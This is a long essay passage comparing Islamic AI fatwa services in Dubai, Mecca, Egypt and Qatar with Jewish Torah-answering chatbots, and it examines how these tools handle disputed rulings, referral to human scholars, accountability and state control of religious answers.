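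Because the software only retrieves prewritten answers, it can't invent a hadith or drop a condition that a jurist attached to his ruling, but it can still retrieve the wrong answer. On a disputed question, every user receives the position the institution chose for its collection, and may never learn that there were others.

### Dubai's list of 205 questions

In October 2019 Dubai's Islamic Affairs and Charitable Activities Department (IACAD) launched Virtual Ifta (*ifta* means issuing fatwas) on its website. Gulf News, in *Dubai launches 'world's first' Artificial Intelligence fatwa service* (2019), reports that it could answer about 205 questions on prayer, in Arabic and English. The service was part of Dubai 10X, a programme meant to keep the city's public services ten years ahead of other cities'.

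*Artificial Intelligence on Sunni Islam's Fatwa Issuance in Dubai and Egypt* (Tsourlaki, 2022) examines how Virtual Ifta worked. The user chose one of four topics (prayer, zakat, purity or worship) and saw a warning that errors were possible. As the user typed, model questions with similar wording appeared, and the user picked the closest. The service then repeated that question and gave the fatwa stored with it. On any other topic, it replied that it was "currently not trained" to answer.

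Suppose the woman in Leeds had asked Virtual Ifta about the funeral prayer for her grandmother in Lahore. If the list of questions included funeral prayers in the absence of the body, she would have received the department's position. Virtual Ifta asked users for a topic but not for their school, so a Hanafi and a Shafi'i would have read the same reply. If the list had only a question about holding a funeral prayer inside a mosque, she might have picked that as the nearest match and received a correct answer to a different question. No mufti would have intervened, although the opening message invited users to contact the department about errors.

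IACAD offered human muftis through other channels, including a WhatsApp service that put questioners in direct contact with a mufti. In September 2020, IACAD (2020) reported an 88% rise in requests to that service. Tariq Al Emadi, the head of the department's fatwa section, said it also wanted to use AI to give everyone what IACAD called "a smart personal Mufti", available day and night.

Virtual Ifta was gone by March 2022. Pimentel's *Chat GPMufti* says the government ended it within two years as it turned to more business-oriented uses of AI. Tsourlaki found no official explanation and assumed that few people had used it. Neither gives usage figures. Demand for human muftis continued, since Dubai Media Office's *Over 13,500 Service Requests Received by IACAD in Q1 2025* reports 3,259 fatwas from the department in three months, about 36 a day.

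*Cyber-Sheikh*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a further hope that the chatbot would help Dubai counter religious radicalisation. Some scholars objected that the chatbot avoided the questions that matter for that purpose, such as those about sin and religious violence. The objection applies to fixed lists of answers generally, because institutions can most easily approve answers in advance on routine matters, where a bad answer from another source would do the least harm.

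### Scholars by video in Mecca

The Grand Mosque in Mecca receives Muslims of every school, so it is hard to give everyone there the same answer. *Robots provide fatwa issuance in Makkah* (Arab News, 2022) describes touch-screen guidance robots that supported eleven languages and could explain rituals and connect pilgrims to scholars remotely. In 2025 the Presidency of Religious Affairs, the Saudi state body that provides religious services at the mosque, added two AI robots called Manara ("beacon").

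Of these services, Manara 2 has the clearest rule for handing a question to a human. Gulf News's *New AI robot at Mecca's Grand Mosque answers pilgrims' religious questions* explains that the robot answers from an "integrated, governed database" and connects the pilgrim to a scholar by video if the question is not in the database. Saudi Gazette's *New AI-powered robot enhances pilgrim experience at Grand Mosque in Makkah* (2025) describes the same arrangement. A pilgrim with an unusual problem can explain it to a mufti within minutes, which no other chatbot in this comparison offers.

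However, the robot calls a scholar when it has no answer, and its database may well contain an answer to a disputed question. Men and women circle the Kaaba together in crowds and often brush against each other. Shafi'i jurists require wudu for the circling and hold that such skin contact breaks it. A Shafi'i pilgrim from Indonesia could ask the robot whether he must leave and wash again. Abd al-Aziz ibn Baz, Saudi Arabia's Grand Mufti in the 1990s, held that touching a woman does not break wudu. If the database follows his view, the robot will answer no without offering to call a scholar.

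The pilgrim might be glad of that answer, and many Shafi'i teachers let pilgrims follow another school on this point because their own rule is so hard to keep in the crowd. But he would still want to know that he was changing schools, so that he could avoid mixing the two schools' rules. The chatbot would do better to send a question to a scholar, or at least name the schools, whenever the database marks its answer as disputed.

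### Al-Azhar's plan

Egypt has two large fatwa institutions, and reports sometimes confuse them. Dar Al-Ifta is the office of the Grand Mufti, while the Al-Azhar Fatwa Global Centre belongs to Al-Azhar. The centre announced an AI system in January 2020, less than three months after Dubai's launch. It had received more than 677,000 requests by phone or electronically in 2019, or over 1,850 a day.

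Two employees explained the plan to Tsourlaki on condition of anonymity. The centre would first collect fatwas already in circulation and store the ones it approved. Where it found a "deviating" fatwa, one of its muftis would write a "corrective" one to replace it. The software would then match users' questions to stored fatwas, much as Virtual Ifta did, but on any topic. Finally, a mufti would contact each user to check that the answer fitted.

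That last step would involve human muftis more than any of the other designs and take more of their time, because it doesn't depend on the software detecting a problem. If requests matched their 2019 volume, muftis would have to make 1,850 calls a day, which is the workload the software was supposed to relieve. As of March 2022 the system was not yet running, and the staff were still collecting data.

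Qatar's religious affairs ministry has since added AI to an existing archive by launching "Live Fatwas" on Islamweb. The service gives quick access to the site's collected fatwas, according to Qatar News Agency's *Ministry of Awqaf Launches Live Fatwas Service on Islamweb*. Language models make such archives easier to search, but they also weaken the guarantee that a mufti has approved each answer, because a mufti who approved a fatwa did not approve a model's summary of it.

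### What Dar Al-Ifta prohibited

In January 2026 Dar Al-Ifta answered a Muslim who had asked about using AI to interpret the Quran. *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (Aaj News, 2026) reports that Dar Al-Ifta forbade relying "independently or entirely" on AI-generated interpretations. In *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?* (Gulf News), Ata reports that the Grand Mufti, Nazir 'Ayyad, also warned against relying "solely" on AI.

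Some coverage reported this as a total ban. Middle East AI News' *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation* keeps the qualification in the article but not in the headline. ProPakistani's *Fatwa Issued Against Use of AI for Quran Tafseer* (2026) opens with an unqualified statement that using AI to interpret or explain the Quran is impermissible. Those headlines are inaccurate. Under the wording Aaj News reports, a Muslim who asks a chatbot about a verse and then checks the reply in a recognised commentary has not relied entirely on the chatbot. It is less clear how much checking is enough.

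Middle East AI News also links to another, stricter ruling, *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, by Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta. It concludes that relying on AI applications to obtain a fatwa is impermissible, without limiting this to relying on them "solely" or "entirely". Even so, Dar Al-Ifta has no general objection to AI. It begins from the principle that technology is permissible and that its ruling depends on the purpose it serves. It starts from the same presumption in *The use of artificial intelligence in the creation of electronic Mushafs* (a *mushaf* is a copy of the Quran). In August 2025, according to TechNave's *UAE and Egypt explore AI to modernise fatwa delivery*, 'Ayyad met an Emirati official to discuss using AI in fatwa work.

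*Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas* (Al-Sharif, 2026), published on the website of Jordan's Ifta Department, sets similar limits. It says a mufti may use AI to gather opinions, index evidence and identify the exact point in dispute, but may not let it issue the fatwa and should tell the questioner that AI was only a tool. In Malaysia, *Artificial Intelligence in the Realm of Fatwa* (Meerangani, Rosele and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. One of the researchers works in the fatwa department of the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office, but the paper is academic research, not a ruling by that office.

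### Four objections and their answers

The first objection concerns training. Dar Al-Ifta says a mufti must be, among other things, upright, vigilant and able to derive rulings. It also says experience has shown that AI answers are sometimes right, sometimes wrong and sometimes contrary to established rulings. It gives no figures, but the published tests of language models on Islamic law support the general point. Al-Sharif adds that AI can't tell a stronger opinion from a weaker one.

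Better models may resolve some of these objections, and Dar Al-Ifta itself refers to "current applications". Al-Sharif's point is harder to assess, because which opinion is stronger often depends on the school, as with funeral prayers in absentia. Human services also fall short of the ideal mufti. Tsourlaki cites Egyptian research that found the volume of requests had led Dar Al-Ifta to offer fatwas by "non-qualified or non-specialized scholars".

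A second objection is that software lacks information about the person asking. 'Ayyad's *Resolving Family Issues* applies this objection to marriage, where someone who reads that a divorce has taken effect may act on it at once. Suppose a husband shouts "I divorce you" three times during a quarrel and then asks a chatbot whether he is still married. The four Sunni schools traditionally count this as three divorces, which end the marriage and bar the couple from remarrying unless the wife has first married someone else and that marriage has ended. Ibn Taymiyya counted it as one divorce, which the husband can revoke during her waiting period. Egyptian law has taken the second view since 1929.

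A chatbot could set out both positions correctly and still fail this couple. A mufti would ask exactly what the husband said, whether he was too angry to know what he was saying, and whether he had divorced his wife before. The mufti might also find that the couple needed a mediator more than a ruling. 'Ayyad cites the Quran's instruction to appoint an arbiter from each family when a marriage is in danger.

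A chatbot can also ask questions. It could take the husband through the facts in order, and some people would admit more to a machine than to a cleric. But it would have only his account, and it couldn't call his wife. The objection also applies to the stored answers of official services, which muftis wrote without knowing who would read them. It is much weaker for a question like whether camel meat breaks wudu, where a mufti would need to know little more than the user's school.

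The third objection, accountability, would remain even if a model never made a mistake. Dar Al-Ifta quotes al-Nawawi's description of the mufti as an heir of the prophets who, in an older saying, signs on God's behalf. A mufti who misleads someone expects to answer for it before God. Software can't do that, nor can it meet Dar Al-Ifta's requirement that a mufti be a legally accountable Muslim.

An official service can meet this objection if a named mufti takes responsibility for each stored answer. Al-Sharif insists that the mufti bears full responsibility and must not pass on a ruling he doesn't understand. A general chatbot's best defence is that it need not issue fatwas. It can report that Malikis and Shafi'is disagree, as an encyclopedia does, without anyone having to answer before God for the user. 'Ayyad explicitly approves of using AI to "explore different scholarly opinions" before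 going to a scholar, so the authorities who oppose AI fatwas leave room for parallel answers.

The last objection concerns transmission. A traditional scholar studied a book with a teacher who had studied it with his own teacher, and could often name the chain back to the author. According to Middle East AI News, Dar Al-Ifta complained that models mix material from sources with conflicting methods, some of it from unqualified bodies. Stored fatwas solve this problem if they include their authors' names. Citations solve only part of it, because they let a user trace each text a chatbot used, but the chatbot may still join a Hanafi premise to a Shafi'i conclusion and produce a ruling that no scholar taught.

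All four objections assume that the questioner can reach a qualified mufti, and many can't. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, in *E-Fatwa in the AI Age*, calls the need for accessible guidance among Muslim minorities "more urgent than ever". In 2024 it issued 3,470 fatwas through FatwaPro, its app for them, which is fewer than ten a day for users in the United States, Britain, South-East Asia and the Gulf. If no mufti replies to the woman in Leeds in time, a chatbot that states the four schools' positions helps her more than no answer, even though it can't give her a fatwa. 'Ayyad seems to accept part of this argument, since he writes that telling people to avoid technology is not enough.

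Ordinary believers also tell researchers they are wary of AI. Tsourlaki surveyed 55 English-speaking Sunnis on Facebook, and 96.3% said they wouldn't trust a fatwa issued by a computer, though that figure includes the 34.5% who had doubts but would follow it anyway. About 42% already used fatwas from online archives, which muftis had written for other people's circumstances. The sample is small, and attitudes may have changed a good deal since the survey, which predates ChatGPT.

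### A government's preferred view

Each of these services belongs to a state or to an institution close to one. Tsourlaki criticises the Egyptian plan most sharply. One employee told her the system would "leave no space for wrong ideology", and she concludes that replacing every fatwa that departs from the centre's thinking would remove ideological pluralism within Islam.

The centre's aim of countering extremism is legitimate. Tsourlaki describes how a supposed fatwa circulated against a French teacher before an eighteen-year-old beheaded him in 2020, and such a fatwa falls outside any recognised disagreement among jurists. Al-Azhar also teaches all four Sunni schools, so its muftis might well have left ordinary disputes alone. The danger lies in the test the employees described, which was whether a fatwa agreed with the centre. Ibn Taymiyya went to prison for his opinion on triple divorce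 because it departed from what other jurists considered a consensus. A medieval version of the plan would have replaced his fatwa with a corrective one, making it harder for Egypt's legislators to find six centuries later.

In the United Arab Emirates the restriction has the force of law. *Federal Law No. (3) of 2024 Regarding the UAE Council for Fatwa* (2024), on the UAE Legislation portal, distinguishes private from public fatwas. Private fatwas concern an individual's worship and transactions, and local authorities such as IACAD may issue them or license others to do so. Only the Council for Fatwa may issue public fatwas, which concern contemporary issues that affect the country's stability or could divide society. Public fatwas bind everyone, and Article 14 forbids anyone to challenge or question them through any medium, although the Council must set up a procedure for requesting reconsideration.

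Offenders face fines of 10,000 to 200,000 dirhams (about $2,700 to $54,500), doubled for a repeat offence, and a court may block a website for up to a year. Prosecutors need a written request from the Council's chairman or his delegate. *Dh200,000 fine* (Khaleej Times) reports a crackdown by the Council on unauthorised online fatwa accounts. *UAE Fatwa Council warns against social media fatwas* (Ata) reports the Council's advice to take rulings only from official institutions and licensed scholars.

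The law also requires the Council to develop digital services, and the Council takes questions through its website. A chatbot on that site would have to give the Council's position on any public matter. The consequences are more serious for other chatbots because the law, though it doesn't mention AI, defines a fatwa as the expression of an opinion on Islamic law and covers digital platforms. If the Council issued a public fatwa allowing a form of insurance that many jurists forbid, a chatbot that set out both views might count as questioning the fatwa, and its answer would then be illegal. A court could also decide that reporting another view doesn't amount to endorsing it.

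Article 13 forbids the Council and licensed muftis to issue fatwas on subjects that Emirati law regulates. That law covers divorce and inheritance, so on a literal reading an official service could not explain how the schools would divide an estate between a grandfather and a brother. It would have to send them to the statute or the courts.

Islamic law has long let governments settle some disputes. Dar Al-Ifta's quotation on changing customs comes from a book that al-Qarafi, a thirteenth-century Maliki jurist, wrote to explain how a fatwa differs from a judge's decision. A judge may choose one valid opinion and bind the parties to it, because a couple can't be both married and divorced. But al-Qarafi held that judges can't do this for acts of worship, on which a scholar can only give an opinion. Even in worldly matters, a judge's decision ends the case, but jurists may keep teaching the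 other view.

By that standard, the Emirati law is partly traditional, because it leaves worship largely to private fatwas and reserves binding ones for public affairs. But its ban on questioning binding fatwas goes further than al-Qarafi allowed a judge to go. A robot in Mecca that gives one ruling on wudu doesn't stop anyone from disagreeing, but presenting its answer as simply the Islamic ruling would give an official opinion an authority over worship that al-Qarafi denied even to judges.

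If governments stayed out, someone else would still control which answers believers see. Middle East Forum's *Who Controls the Fatwa in the AI Age?*, an opinion piece by a postgraduate student, points out that Middle Eastern states already regulate clerics and mosques, and argues that technology companies are gaining similar power because their systems determine which answers a believer sees first. One of Tsourlaki's respondents worried about scholars and organisations that governments control, and several wanted to know whose ideas had gone into the software. An official service such as IACAD's at least identifies the institution behind a ruling, so users can judge the source, which they can't do with an unlabelled Hanafi answer from a general chatbot.

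Official services could keep their authority and still show disagreement. Meerangani and colleagues want AI in Malaysia to fit the Shafi'i school, which predominates there, so that it doesn't undermine the state muftis' rulings. That is a reason to put the Shafi'i ruling first. Each stored answer could also include a mufti-approved sentence naming the schools that disagree, which would take very little work for a service with 205 questions.

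## Giving sources without a ruling: Torah-answering tools

An official fatwa service chooses its ruling before anyone asks. Most makers of Jewish chatbots promise only texts, background or general guidance, and tell users to get a ruling (psak) from a rabbi. Halakha distinguishes such help from a ruling, but the distinction is hard to maintain when a chatbot answers in full sentences.

### Information and psak

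Jewish law books include rejected opinions. The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, records the views of individual sages even when the law follows the majority. One reason it gives is that a later court may want to rely on such a view. Finding a permissive opinion in a respected book therefore doesn't alone establish that a reader may act on it.

Gil Student, a rabbi at the Orthodox Union (OU), the main organisation of American Orthodox synagogues, explains the difference between passing on information and ruling in Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* The Talmud forbids a student to rule in front of his teacher. Meir of Rothenburg, a thirteenth-century German authority, made an exception for a student who only repeats a ruling from a book, since he is passing on information. A real ruling requires weighing a new case. In Student's view, a rabbi who decides whether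 a chicken is kosher also fixes its status for the person who asked.

That would explain a Talmudic rule that Scribe Quarterly (2025) prints in translation. Someone who has been told by one sage that something is forbidden may not ask another sage to permit it. If two sages sit together and disagree, the questioner follows the one who is wiser and has the majority with him. If neither meets both conditions, the questioner follows the stricter one.

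A question that a J. Weekly writer asked a chatbot trained on Jewish texts shows how much a decisor (a rabbi who rules on Jewish law) adds. Observant Jews do not switch on lights on the Sabbath, but the writer's building has motion-sensor lights in the shared hallway, which is the only way out. The chatbot answered in nine seconds with 327 words and four suggestions. The first two were that setting off the sensor might count as indirect action or as an unintended result. The others were to do the act in an unusual way, such as pressing a button with a knuckle, and to consult a local Orthodox rabbi.

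The first three are real legal categories, but none settles the matter. The standard Ashkenazi gloss on the *Shulchan Aruch*, the sixteenth-century code of Jewish law, allows indirect action only to prevent a loss. The law excuses an unintended result unless it is inevitable, and a working sensor makes it inevitable. Acting in an unusual way makes a prohibition less severe without removing it, and a motion sensor has no button to press in an unusual way. In the eleventh century, Nathan of Rome permitted even an inevitable result if the person has no interest in it, but most authorities disagreed. A rabbi deciding the case might still say yes to the tenant by combining Nathan's opinion with the facts that the hallway is already bright enough and the tenant has no other exit, but he might say no to a neighbour with a back door.

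Raskin, a rabbi of the Chabad Hasidic community in Petah Tikva, Israel, describes this kind of combining in *AI Paskening Halacha*. He writes that a rabbi sometimes combines several opinions, including some he would not ordinarily rely on, and learns which ones he may use this way by apprenticing with an older rabbi. A rabbi also has to know the sources, the facts and the questioner, including how observant the questioner is. Rabbis often give different people conflicting rulings on the same question.

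### Where the tools stop

Four tools stop short of a ruling, at different points. Sefaria, a free online library of Jewish texts, has a guide to Pirkei Avot, the part of the Mishnah that collects ethical sayings. Readers of Michael Abraham, an Israeli rabbi and philosopher, built *Michi-bot* from his writings. Israel365 News' *New “Rabbi AI” to Meet the Growing Demand for Rabbinic Guidance* (2025) describes Rabbi AI, which the Orthodox outreach organisation Aish released. Beon.tech's *RabbiGPT* describes a software company's phone app.

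| Tool | Corpus | Persona | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirkei Avot guide | Commentaries in Sefaria's library | None | Summaries of several commentators, with links |
| Michi-bot | Abraham's books, articles and posts | None, though it reconstructs one man's views | Abraham's probable position, with a warning not to rule from it |
| Rabbi AI | Aish's articles, courses, lectures and books | A named Aish rabbi | Guidance, with a human rabbi on request |
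| RabbiGPT | An unnamed "vast library" of legal texts | An Orthodox rabbi | Answers on religious law, with a disclaimer |

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of any of these tools on a set of disputed questions. This section therefore describes the design of the Pirkei Avot guide, Michi-bot and RabbiGPT. For Rabbi AI, there is one recorded exchange.

Sefaria built its guide around questions that commentators debate. Its engineers gave Google's Gemini each passage with its commentaries and prompted it to find those questions and summarise each commentator's answer. A second model, Claude Opus 3, scored the results from one to ten for relevance and accuracy. Staff reviewed every result and rechecked those that scored five or lower. A user clicks on a saying, picks a question and reads what several commentators answered, which makes this the clearest case of parallel answers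 among the Jewish tools. Ethical sayings are also the easiest material for this approach, because few people urgently need to know which commentator is right.

Michi-bot gives the views of one thinker, Abraham, and attributes them to him. Its instructions describe each reply as a computer reconstruction, not Abraham's official position. They also warn that the material is mostly philosophical and should not be used to decide points of law. Users can ask for exact quotations with links, or for a comparison of what Abraham wrote at different times. *AI Rabbi*, an app by the ultra-Orthodox rabbi Yaron Reuven, also draws on one man's teachings, but its description promises answers "straight from kosher, authentic Orthodox sources". A user could easily mistake Reuven's opinion for the position of Orthodox Judaism.

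RabbiGPT lets users set their own tradition, which matters because the right answer can depend on it. On Passover, for example, many Jews of Middle Eastern descent eat rice, while Jews of Eastern European descent traditionally don't. One reviewer complained that the settings had no option for Israelis, the ultra-Orthodox or converts. A disclaimer in the app's description tells users not to treat it as a guide to personal decisions or a source of legal consultation. But the same description invites questions about the Sabbath and kosher food, and someone who asks whether a spoon is still kosher presumably plans to act on the answer.

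A different product with nearly the same name, Rabbina's *Meet Rabbi GPT*, avoids the contradiction by blocking legal questions and keeping to Bible stories and the weekly reading. FrumGPT, a text-message chatbot, does the opposite and answers legal questions directly. In The Forward's *Does the Orthodox ChatGPT think women can be rabbis?*, it answers that the role is "not appropriate" for a woman, citing the authority of many great scholars. Most Orthodox rabbis would agree, and an OU panel ruled that way in 2017, but a few Orthodox institutions do ordain women.

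### A chat with a rabbi behind it

Aish already had an online chat when it released Rabbi AI in August 2025. Three rabbis in different parts of the world staffed the chat around the clock, except on the Sabbath. Noah Levin, Aish's chief product officer, told Israel365 News that the rabbis could manage about a hundred full conversations a day. In a limited test on the same website, Rabbi AI handled more than 5,000 in what he called a short time. These figures come from Aish and measure only the number of conversations.

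The software flags a conversation for a human rabbi if the user asks for one or if the question goes beyond what it can answer, and the rabbi can then read the earlier messages. Otherwise nobody reads it, partly for privacy and partly because there are too many conversations. As with the robot in Mecca, a user who receives only one side of a dispute has no reason to ask for a human, and no rabbi will find the omission later.

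Levin told eJewishPhilanthropy that some users object that the AI rabbi doesn't always give decisive answers in Jewish law (*As AI spreads, Jewish groups grapple with what it means for Torah*). A notice above the chat tells users to consult a qualified rabbi for real-life decisions.

The reporter asked it what Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and legal authority, would say about stem-cell research. An AI version of Daniel Rowe, a real Aish rabbi, replied that Maimonides never discussed stem cells, that saving a life overrides nearly every commandment, and that he would probably permit the research if it really saved lives. It added that he would want to know where the cells came from, which was a question for contemporary authorities.

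That is a cautious single answer that ends with a referral, in the right place. Jewish law does not allow murder to save a life, so much depends on how it classifies destroying an embryo. Maimonides wrote that a foetus which endangers its mother may be killed because it resembles a pursuer trying to kill her. Later authorities have disagreed about whether this gave the foetus more protection than other jurists did. The published excerpts mention neither the passage nor the disagreement, so the reporter learned that there was a difficulty but not what it was.

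Michael Kellman, Sefaria's chief product officer, had seen another developer's "Maimonides bot" take questions on the same subject. He told eJewishPhilanthropy that Sefaria was "running in the other direction".

### Broyde's experiment

The best-documented attempt to get a legal conclusion from a chatbot is a single question that Michael Broyde asked GPT-4 in 2023. Broyde is a law professor at Emory University and a former director of the Beth Din of America, a rabbinical court. His *AI and Jewish Law* prints the replies at length.

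Priests who trace their descent to Moses' brother Aaron bless the congregation during the synagogue service. Broyde asked the model whether a priest in a same-sex marriage may take part. Almost nobody had written about this, so the model could not simply repeat an existing answer. Broyde had just worked out his own answer in a separate article, where he concluded that Jewish law permits it and that a community could forbid it only as an exceptional measure.

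He pasted the texts from that article into ChatGPT one at a time and asked for translations. They include the *Arukh HaShulchan*, a nineteenth-century code, and *Yalkut Yosef*, a modern Sephardic one, and they deal with which sins disqualify a priest from giving the blessing. None mentions same-sex marriage. Then he asked for about 500 words on his question.

GPT-4's answer was that a sinning priest may generally still bless, because the blessing comes from God and nobody should tell a sinner to give up a commandment as well. The answer included exceptions for a priest who publicly breaks the Sabbath and for one who breaks the special rules of the priesthood, for example by marrying a divorcee. Same-sex relations are a serious sin in traditional law but fall under neither exception. The answer's conclusion was that the priest "may technically still be allowed" to bless, though many Orthodox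 rabbis might object.

Broyde asked it to try again. The second reply made the main distinction more clearly: the ban on sex between men applies to every Jewish man, so breaking it is not a specifically priestly offence. A third reply, with "even more complex analysis", added that a congregation's hostility could disqualify a priest, and left the decision to a rabbi. Broyde asked for 2,500 words in the fourth reply, which named none of the codes he had supplied and, unlike the earlier replies, said that many authorities would probably consider the priest ineligible. Finally, he asked for the strongest case against the priest and got a competent one.

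He thought the first answer was good, the second better and the long essay weaker. Even the second missed that three of its sources all seemed to permit the blessing. He was impressed that the case against the priest brought in *marit ayin*, a concept absent from his texts. In the Talmud it covers a permitted act that looks like a forbidden one. GPT-4 used it to mean public perception in general, as people often do in conversation, and a stricter examiner might have marked that down. The same reply cited a page of the Talmud on priests disqualified for "various transgressions", but the relevant passage is on the other side of the leaf and concerns only a priest who has killed someone.

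Paul Wolpe, a colleague at Emory, asked nearly the same question from his own account without supplying any texts. The answer surveyed traditional and progressive attitudes but cited no legal sources, and Broyde judged it almost worthless as law. The sources had clearly made the difference, but Broyde had picked them, as his friend Steven Weiner pointed out. A short, relevant selection makes a legal problem more like reading comprehension, and GPT-4 might have argued much less well if it had to choose from thousands of texts on priests and sexuality. Broyde agreed that this needed testing.

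He was also marking the answers against his own published conclusion. He called a "no" from RavGPT, a chatbot that specialises in Jewish law, "plainly wrong". Its reasoning was poor, since it treated the marriage as a breach of the priests' special marriage rules. But another rabbi could reach the same conclusion with better reasoning, and because the question is so new, it is safer to say that RavGPT's argument was wrong than that its ruling was.

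### What better accuracy would fix

Daniel Mann answers readers' questions for the OU and Eretz Hemdah, a Jerusalem institute that trains rabbis and religious judges. In August 2026 a reader asked him how far it is responsible to use AI for practical halakha. In *AI for Halacha*, Mann calls current models brilliant in places and "totally unreliable". They quote sources that don't exist, and they miss part of a question and answer a similar one instead. They also interpret one source correctly without taking into account that most authorities disagree with it. This last mistake is the most dangerous for someone trying to follow mainstream practice.

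While writing, Mann asked three models which blessings Jews say before eating each of seven foods. All three were right about the foods with one correct answer. On the foods that authorities dispute, the models' answers differed and their accuracy varied. Mann doesn't name the foods, but chocolate would be a fair example of a disputed one. Most people say the general blessing over it, while Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a leading twentieth-century authority on Jewish law, saw grounds for the blessing on tree fruit because cocoa grows on trees. Seven foods is a tiny sample, but Mann separated the disputed foods from the undisputed ones, which many larger tests don't do.

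Because of these faults, Mann advises that a scholar may use AI to find opinions and approaches if he checks everything, but considers it "usually highly irresponsible" for anyone else to use it as a source of Torah information. Better models would weaken that advice, and Mann expects people to trust a future AI on clearly established law, which they now ask a knowledgeable friend about.

An accurate answer also depends partly on knowing who is asking. Broyde points out that ChatGPT already answers differently if a user says which community he belongs to. A Hasid who asks about eating matzah soaked in liquid on Passover, which many Hasidim avoid, should get a different answer from a Jew whose family came from Iraq. What people leave out is harder for a machine to learn. On the podcast 18Forty, Zach Fish, who builds transcription software for Torah lectures, doubted that a chatbot's one-line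 memories of a user could match a rabbi's understanding. Student replied that rabbis gain that understanding through training, and that experienced rabbis could train a machine too.

### What it would not fix

Raskin's main objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Deuteronomy tells the Israelites to take hard cases to the judge "in those days", and the Talmud reads this as telling people to use the judges of their own time, however much greater the earlier ones were. Raskin concludes that only a soul in a body can rule. By this reasoning, a model trained on every past authority would be no substitute for an ordinary living rabbi.

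Mann cites the same chapter of Deuteronomy for questions that need a real ruling, along with a story from the Talmud. Rabbi Eliezer disagreed with his colleagues about the purity of an oven, and a voice from heaven announced that he was right. Rabbi Joshua answered that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority's view stood. By the same reasoning, a high benchmark score would not entitle an AI tool to overrule the sages.

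Student has a different reason. He regards a ruling as an act of worship that only someone bound by the commandments can perform. In principle, a learned Jewish woman or child could give one, but a learned gentile or a machine could only look up an existing ruling. Raskin also holds that God helps an upright rabbi to rule correctly in a genuine case. In Jewish Vues, Student is less sure that this excludes a machine, and asks why the help couldn't come through an AI if it is for the questioner's sake.

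Aryeh Klapper, who heads the Center for Modern Torah Leadership in Boston, expects machines to match the average rabbi on most routine questions fairly soon. He worries about responsibility, because a person can transfer part of it to a rabbi but none to software. He asked on 18Forty who would bring the sin offering if a machine's answer were wrong. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta makes much the same objection about muftis.

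Abraham argues in his 2023 column *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings* that no principle forbids a machine to rule. He says formal authority belonged to the Sanhedrin, the ancient high court, and perhaps to the Talmud. In his view, rabbis today have no such authority. People rely on them because they know the law, and could rely on a machine that knew it as well as they do. Whether a machine does is an empirical question, and Abraham suggests rabbinic ordination exams as one test. The newsletter article *LLM Semicha, Part I* applies this test using questions from an Israeli Chief Rabbinate exam. Abraham says, though, that such exams don't seem to test original thought.

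Abraham scorns a saying that another Israeli rabbi, Yaakov Ariel, quotes with approval: a scribe who makes a mistake in checking a Torah scroll is preferable to a computer that doesn't. Yuval Cherlow, also an Israeli rabbi, had argued that people bring a question to a rabbi partly to have a relationship with him. Abraham answers that those people should go to a rabbi, and that this is no reason to forbid everyone else from using a machine.

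The disagreement with Raskin comes down to whether the verse about judges applies to ordinary rabbis, which better software cannot settle. In context, the verse concerns a central court, which supports Abraham's position. But *Sefer HaChinuch*, a medieval guide to the commandments, extends the duty of obedience to the sages of every generation, and many Orthodox Jews understand it that way.

All of these rabbis are Orthodox, and the argument would be different in other Jewish movements. The Conservative movement's law committee can approve contradictory opinions on one question, as it did on homosexuality in 2006, when it left each congregation's rabbi to choose. A chatbot that listed those opinions would accurately report the movement's position, but the choice would still belong to a rabbi. Reform Judaism treats its rabbis' legal opinions as advice and leaves the decision to the individual,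 so an objection based on who has the authority to rule would probably carry less weight there.

### Options, quotations or an answer

Abraham also has an unusual view of the decisor's role. He thinks the expert should set out the legal options with the "price" of each, and the questioner should choose. On this view, the decisor's whole job is to provide a good set of parallel answers, which a machine could do.

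Klapper agrees that most halakhic questions have several legitimate answers, but asks how a layperson should choose one. Someone who accepts whatever a chatbot offers may end up with a religious life that makes no sense as a whole. He suggests a tool that shows, next to each possible ruling, the answers to nine other questions under the same approach. The user would then choose between two sets of ten answers, which makes it harder to pick only the convenient ones. Broyde would still want a rabbi involved, because people who decide whether their own need is great enough for a lenient opinion are judges in their own case.

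Fish prefers to have the machine generate as little text as possible. In the method he calls deterministic quoting, a language model still chooses which passage to show, but ordinary software copies the source text, including any mistakes in it. Fanar-Sadiq handles verses of the Quran in much the same way.

Student wanted the OU's chatbot to work like this, but testers told him that nobody wanted a chatbot that only quotes. The chatbot is part of Ohrbit, an app that the OU released in February 2026, and according to Jewish Action it can draw on some 150,000 recorded classes by speakers from across Orthodoxy. In The Times of Israel's *I Spent a Day Trying to Break the OU’s Torah AI*, a user asked the finished version to summarise the ruling in which Moshe Feinstein, a leading American decisor, permitted microphones on the Sabbath. Feinstein had actually forbidden them, and Ohrbit corrected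 the premise. The test shows that it could report one authority's position. Asking whether microphones are allowed at all would have been a harder test, since some Orthodox rabbis permit specially designed ones.

Student explained the testers' reaction with the example of a hiker in a forest at sunset who wants to know whether there is still time for the afternoon prayer. Authorities differ on whether the time runs out at sunset or somewhat later. An answer that accurately quoted both views could leave the hiker, who has no rabbi to call, unsure which deadline to follow when one has already passed.

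## Correcting or withdrawing a chatbot: what religious leaders have asked for

Testers influenced the OU's chatbot before its release, when Student could still change the design. Most complaints about religious chatbots come after release, from users or clergy who object to an answer. They usually have to persuade the private developer that owns the chatbot to act.

| Remedy | Who can carry it out | Effect on a one-sided answer |
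|---|---|---|
| Add a disclaimer | The developer | The answer stays the same, but the user knows it isn't a ruling |
| Change the instructions or persona | The developer | Can make the chatbot mention other positions |
| Change the texts or their ranking | The developer | Can supply positions that the search was missing |
| Replace the language model | The developer or the model's supplier | Hard to predict, since the new model has its own defaults |
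| Have scholars review the answers | The developer, if scholars agree to help | Depends on which school the scholars follow |
| Withdraw the chatbot | The developer, a supplier it relies on, or in some countries a court | Removes the answer, though users can ask another chatbot |
| Prohibit it | A religious body for its followers, or a state within its territory | May leave the chatbot running |

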